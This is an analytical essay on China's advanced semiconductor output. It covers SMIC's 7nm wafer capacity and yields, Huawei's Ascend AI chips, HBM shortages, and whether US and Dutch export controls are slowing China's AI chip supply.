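In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a rare estimate of China's advanced chip output, based on unnamed sources. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the estimate as fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Some of the sources also said Beijing was aiming for another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

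Neither TrendForce's summary nor Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives the period in which China was producing these wafers. It is almost certainly a month, which is how the industry normally counts capacity. Producing 20,000 wafers a year would be too few to supply the tens of millions of phone processors Huawei needs. A 12-inch wafer holds about 600 phone chips of 107mm², so that many wafers would yield about 12 million, even if every die worked and SMIC made no AI chips.

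If the figure is monthly and refers to 12-inch wafers, 20,000 of them equal 45,000 8-inch equivalents, or about 4% of SMIC's total capacity. Most of these wafers were probably SMIC's, since it was then the only Chinese foundry making 7nm chips. A change in its advanced output might therefore not be visible in the quarterly results. If that output had fallen by half while its other output grew by 3%, SMIC's total would still have risen.

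Phone and AI chips compete for these wafers. If Huawei takes 40 million phone chips a year, they would use about 7,000 wafers a month at a yield of 81%. The remaining 13,000 could provide about 270,000 working AI dies a month at the yield in the same row of the earlier table. At a phone yield of 50%, the phone chips would use about 11,000 wafers, and the other 9,000 would provide roughly 10,000 AI dies. These are not estimates of actual output, and clustered defects would narrow the gap, but they show that a wafer count is of little use for estimating chip output without a yield.

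### Plans to expand

TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. The newspaper also reported that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Together the three could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. SMIC's results neither confirm nor rule out the doubling.

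SMIC's recent growth suggests that Nikkei's targets are ambitious. Its monthly capacity grew by the equivalent of about 9,000 12-inch wafers in the third quarter of 2026, and by roughly 26,000 over the first nine months. At that pace it would take more than two years to add 80,000 wafers a month, even if all the new capacity were advanced. SMIC could go faster by converting older lines, and other companies will contribute. The 2030 target of 500,000 12-inch wafers, if it is also monthly, would roughly equal SMIC's entire current capacity across all nodes.

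Equipment is also slow to arrive. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Che and Baptista, November 2026) reported that some of SMIC's orders were taking more than 24 months to deliver, which would affect its spending this year. The article does not specify which tools were late or whether export controls were to blame. A machine that takes two years to arrive will not help SMIC meet a target for early 2028 unless SMIC had already ordered it when the article appeared. The article also gives SMIC's expected revenue for the year as more than $1.2 billion, evidently a slip for $12 billion, since the third quarter alone brought in $3.19 billion.

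SMIC may soon have a domestic competitor. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, was preparing a 7nm process at a Shanghai plant that makes 22nm and 28nm chips. Fanny Potkin, not Che, wrote the story, which drew on four unnamed people. Two said the plant aimed for a few thousand wafers a month by year-end. One said Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, was already using the line for a prototype.

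Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had developed the process or how efficient it was. Three of the sources said Huawei had worked with the company, and another said SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei, was among its suppliers. If Hua Hong meets its goal, it could raise China's advanced capacity by a tenth or more. The increase in working chips would probably be smaller at first, because a new line usually starts with a low yield. In August, Che and Baptista still described SMIC as the only foundry in China mass-producing 7nm processors.

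### Keeping the machines running

Existing capacity also depends on maintenance. Che's September 2024 article *China hit hard by new Dutch export controls on ASML chip-making equipment* explained that servicing is crucial to good yields and that engineers have to be on call around the clock. A person familiar with ASML's operations told the newspaper that losing this support could have a huge short-term impact on China's chip industry.

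The measure was a licence requirement, not a ban. A few days before the article appeared, the Dutch foreign ministry indicated that it was not planning more limits on servicing, according to Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The measure also changed less than the headline suggested, adding two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, to the Dutch list. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) says that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government to ship them, and that newer immersion models already needed Dutch licences.

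Because SMIC is blacklisted, though, a licence requirement could work much like a ban. Paul van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch magazine Bits&Chips, told the newspaper that the Netherlands would stop renewing licences tied to blacklisted Chinese companies and would refuse new applications.

Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned in 2024 that SMIC's most advanced immersion machines might stop working by 2025 without maintenance and new parts. The machines evidently kept running, because SMIC's N+3 process reached the market at the end of 2025. In 2023, analysts told Che in *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine* that new US rules could threaten even China's production of older chips, but so far that production has grown.

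The machines may have survived because the Dutch government granted some licences, or because SMIC found parts elsewhere and trained its own engineers. Che's source close to ASML had considered maintenance a smaller problem than the lack of new machines, because finding parts is easier than building a lithography system from scratch. But poor maintenance can let a machine's alignment drift without stopping it, so that the factory processes as many wafers as before but fewer of the chips work. SMIC's reported capacity and utilisation would not show this drop in working chips.

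## What does the reporting imply about China's supply of AI chips?

Two of Che's reports seem to contradict each other. Che's *US chip restrictions hinder AI ambitions of China's top chip foundry* covered a November 2024 earnings call on which SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, discussed what the company was missing in the AI boom. Silicon UK's *China's SMIC Benefits From AI Chip Boom In Spite Of Sanctions* quoted his remark that "we can't produce competitive products such as GPUs due to caps on manufacturing nodes". Yet in August 2026 Che and Baptista called SMIC the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce CPUs and GPUs at 7nm.

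The difference lies mostly in the word "competitive". SMIC was already making AI chips for Huawei when Zhao spoke, according to industry sources in CSIS's March 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But only about a fifth of the dies worked fully, which made each good one expensive. A foundry can still mass-produce chips that could not compete with Nvidia's in an open market. China's market is not open, and James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argues that US sanctions have given SMIC a captive AI market.

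Zhao also had a reason to be modest in 2024. Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had just accused SMIC of breaking US export rules, citing its expected production of more than a million AI processors for Huawei. McCaul wanted Washington to pause SMIC's licences unless China agreed to an audit.

The Chinese GPU designer MetaX said its C600 went into mass production in May 2026 using only Chinese manufacturing, according to Ma Tong's (2026) article *China's chip push gains momentum* in the state newspaper Global Times. In August Zhao said SMIC had "reached top-tier industry standards", though he was defending price rises at the time. But he still credited that quarter's growth in shipments mainly to chips other than CPUs and GPUs. In 2024 he had similarly identified analogue and power-supply chips as SMIC's AI business.

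### From wafers to finished AI chips

The number of AI accelerators China gets from SMIC's 7nm wafers depends on how many wafers SMIC allocates to them rather than to phone chips, how many of the large dies work, and how many of those survive being joined to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at a packaging plant.

Huawei's main AI chips show how quickly the numbers shrink. The Ascend 910B uses one computing die the size of the AI die in the earlier yield table, about 80 of which fit on a wafer, and the newer 910C uses two. CSIS's sources put the yield at 20%, which leaves 16 working dies, and said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging:

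16 dies ÷ 2 dies per chip × 75% = 6 chips per wafer

The yield is the least certain of these figures. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported about 40%, also from anonymous sources. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggested that it might include dies that worked at reduced performance. For comparison, CSIS puts the defect-free yield of Nvidia's GPUs at about 41.5% when Nvidia moved them to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020.

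CSIS also puts SMIC's yield for Huawei's phone processors at 50–70%. Under the earlier yield model, even a 70% phone yield would imply a yield of only about 11% for the AI die if defects landed at random. CSIS's phone and AI yield figures are consistent only if the phone yield is near the top of its range and defects cluster. The true AI yield at the time may therefore have been below 20%.

Low yield also affects how SMIC allocates its wafers among products. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that SMIC was giving Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. Their figures also imply that each 910C needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without them, a working pair of dies is useless for large AI models.

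### Che's reports on foreign suppliers

In late 2024 Che wrote a series of articles that together show how much Chinese AI chips still depended on foreign companies. The first, *Huawei's AI chips take another step forward* (29 September), seemed to suggest otherwise. It reported that Huawei had sent samples of the 910C to large Chinese server companies for testing. It cited two sources, one of them a distributor of Huawei's AI chips, who said Huawei was also offering the chip to big internet companies. Che described this as bringing China closer to "another breakthrough" in self-sufficiency.

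On 23 October Che reported that TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) described the discovery as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips itself.

Four days later, in a follow-up that The Korea Times reprinted as *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024), Che reported that TSMC had stopped supplying an unnamed customer after finding one of the customer's chips in a Huawei product. Che wrote that it was still unclear how much TSMC had made for this customer, whether the customer had any link to Huawei, or whether the dies TechInsights found had come through it. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei denied having had chips made there since the US rules changed that year. In January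 2025 Che reported, citing three sources, that TSMC had cut ties with a Singapore-based company after reviewing its clients.

The discovery soon affected other Chinese chip designers. In November, Che reported that TSMC was halting their orders for 7nm AI chips. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters then reported, also from one source, that the US Commerce Department had ordered the halt in a letter to TSMC. DIGITIMES's *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* suggested that Samsung and SMIC might fill the gap.

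SMIC evidently attracted much of this demand. Liang and Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that 15 Chinese AI chipmakers were competing for its 7nm-class capacity by July 2026. They considered the limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the companies' ability to design chips. CSIS's sources said that Huawei had more leverage over SMIC than any other customer, so the halt probably hurt smaller designers most.

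Che's most prescient article in the series, published on 26 November, reported that Washington was preparing to restrict South Korean exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and that industry insiders warned China had few domestic alternatives. Che's 2023 article *China's memory chip efforts face stronger headwinds* had already described foreign memory makers pulling ahead of their Chinese rivals as AI demand grew.

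The restrictions came six days after the November article. They were likely to affect SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US, according to The Japan Times (2024). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that they also covered equipment for making HBM, which would make it harder for China to develop a replacement.

Chinese buyers had months of warning, which delayed the shortage. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. They put China's total supply of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

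In October 2025 TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). At least some units of the chip that Che had linked to a breakthrough in self-sufficiency therefore relied on foreign silicon. Although the chip was designed in China, its arrival was weak evidence of what SMIC could make.

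### How many AI chips China makes

CSIS and Patel and colleagues have published the most detailed public estimates. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* adds a production target that Huawei set for 2026, relayed from a late 2025 Bloomberg report.

| Source and date | Figure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 400,000 910Cs a month, before packaging losses | SMIC makes 50,000 7nm wafers a month and uses them all for Ascend, at a 20% yield |
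| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025 | Huawei uses TSMC and SMIC dies with stockpiled HBM |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 | Only Chinese HBM is available, about 2 million stacks |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | More than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 | HBM is unlimited, SMIC expands as forecast and all its advanced capacity goes to Ascend |
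| Huawei's target, late 2025 | About 600,000 910Cs in 2026 | Huawei doubles its 2025 output |

The figures for 2026 are forecasts or plans, not counts of chips made. The CSIS figure is a hypothetical maximum that assumes SMIC would use all its 7nm wafers for Ascend, which CSIS considered unlikely.

Even the figures for past years are disputed. Huawei made about 300,000 910C chips in 2025 if 600,000 would be double that year's output. Patel and colleagues put the number at 653,000. They also dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips as far too low.

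Huawei's Ascend shipments before 2026 can't be used to work out how many SMIC dies it used. The Ascend chips they list for 2024 and 2025 would contain roughly 2.0–2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. They also estimate that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, while government officials told CSIS that the total was more than 2 million. If the higher figure is right, Huawei could have made nearly all its Ascend chips in those two years without SMIC, even after packaging losses, though it probably did use some SMIC dies.

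Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, after which Huawei would have to rely on SMIC. They estimated SMIC's capacity for 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and CSIS's sources had given a target of 50,000. A few weeks later, Nikkei estimated fewer than 20,000 for all of China. Nikkei may have counted actual output instead of installed capacity, or SMIC may have expanded more slowly than expected.

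HBM would probably be the tighter limit even if Nikkei is right. Suppose SMIC makes 20,000 wafers a month and uses 8,000 of them for phone chips, enough for about 40 million a year at a 70% yield. If all the rest went to Ascend, CSIS's figures would give:

12,000 wafers × 6 chips × 12 months ≈ 860,000 chips a year

That is about three times as many as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support. SMIC's die production would become a tighter limit than HBM only if its yield fell below about 6–7%. This comparison leaves out the other companies competing for the same wafers. SMIC's capacity may well be their main obstacle, as Liang and Li suggest, because Huawei gets priority.

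To meet its own target, Huawei would need about 4.8 million stacks of HBM, more than twice the forecast for Chinese production. Huawei may have had more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis believed, or expected Chinese suppliers to expand faster.

The leading Chinese candidate to make HBM is CXMT, the memory maker that Washington spared in December 2024. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times as much as a year earlier. CXMT attributed the latest increase to more capacity, faster expansion and higher prices. But most memory chips are not HBM, and high prices for ordinary memory give CXMT less reason to convert its lines to HBM.

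Huawei is also developing its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If either company produces HBM in quantity, the low forecast for 2026 will be a poor guide to 2027.

### How much computing the chips provide

Counting chips overstates China's position because each Chinese chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. In June 2024 a Huawei executive said the company's 910B was on par with Nvidia's A100, which had been the most advanced AI chip on the market two years earlier. CSIS cites tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which reportedly found that Huawei's 910C had about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at inference (running a finished model). DeepSeek found the 910C unattractive for training new models.

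If each chip delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance, the 250,000–300,000 chips in the low forecast for 2026 would equal 150,000–180,000 H100s, and Huawei's target of 600,000 would equal about 360,000. According to CSIS, a single data centre owned by the US company xAI already had 200,000 H100s in early 2025.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips and has a higher peak speed than Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*. But one system needs about 3,000 stacks of HBM and, at the yields CSIS gives, the output of 64 SMIC wafers, so building large clusters worsens the chip shortage. They also use more electricity and are harder to run. One Beijing chip investor told the Financial Times that making the chips work together was a bigger bottleneck than getting them.

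Smaller dies could help more. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether SMIC could raise yields by making smaller dies and joining them with advanced packaging. Under the simple yield model, if a large die has a yield of 20%, four dies a quarter of its size would each have a yield of about 67%. The gain would shrink if joining more dies ruined more finished chips, and the method would not ease a shortage of HBM.

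Software is another weakness. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to Huawei's equivalent takes time and money. In October 2024 Che reported that a government-backed Chinese think tank had recommended Nvidia chips for data centres where possible, because of the cost of moving to domestic ones. A week earlier, citing two sources, Che had reported that Chinese authorities were informally telling companies to favour domestic chips. The two articles suggest that political pressure, as well as performance, was creating demand for Ascend.

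Huawei's claims about usage need the same caution. In September 2024, Che reported the company's claim that Ascend products had helped train roughly half of more than 70 leading Chinese language models. Patel and colleagues wrote a year later that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still trained mainly on Nvidia chips. Both claims could be right, since Huawei's figure counts small and large models equally.

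Domestic chips are only part of China's supply. CSIS cites a report that Nvidia shipped China about a million H20s, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in 2024. That is about twice the number of Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis estimates for the same year. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries.

### Whether the controls are working

Analysts draw opposite conclusions from this evidence, and Che draws neither. One group argues that the controls have left China with fewer and weaker chips. The best evidence for this is the gap between the forecasts of 300,000 and 5 million 910Cs for 2026, which is due to the supply of HBM. But the larger figure also depends on SMIC expanding and getting better yields than CSIS reported. At six chips per wafer, 5 million 910Cs would take about 69,000 wafers a month, and Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity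 to reach only 60,000 in 2026.

Equipment controls also seem to have limited supply. CSIS's sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month, including 14nm. A shortage of US tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers held back 7nm production, and the lack of inspection tools also kept yields low. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

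The gap may also widen, because Nvidia can move to each new TSMC process while SMIC is still improving a 7nm-class one. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that SMIC's latest version, N+3, is denser but still has a significant efficiency gap.

This argument is stronger for HBM than for wafers. CSIS reported that SMIC acquired much of the missing equipment from other Chinese factories in early 2025, so that bottleneck may have been temporary. The 5 million figure is also hypothetical, and both CSIS and SemiAnalysis advocate tighter enforcement.

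Others argue that the controls are helping China build a chip industry that will eventually end its need for foreign chips. Sanctions guarantee customers for Chinese suppliers, and the suppliers' products improve as they make more. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. According to Ma Tong, Huawei now expects its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

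China may not need chips as good as Nvidia's. CSIS cites a Barclays forecast that inference would account for 70% of demand for AI computing by 2026, and the 910C does best at inference. If packaging raises yields and Chinese HBM becomes plentiful, large numbers of mediocre chips could meet much of the demand for inference.

It is hard to show that the controls caused this progress. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, before the US restricted AI chips, and Beijing already wanted government agencies to replace foreign technology. Chinese companies would probably have developed their own chips anyway, though with more competition from Nvidia. Not everyone in China is optimistic about manufacturing. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist whom Ma Tong interviewed, said that advanced manufacturing still lagged and that innovative designs were not enough if capacity could not keep up.

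Much of the dispute is about how valuable a delay is. CSIS concedes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, but considers the delay valuable because the US could use the time to extend its lead in AI. *Deepseek* (2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, also concludes that the controls have only delayed Chinese innovation, but argues that Washington should therefore rethink its strategy.
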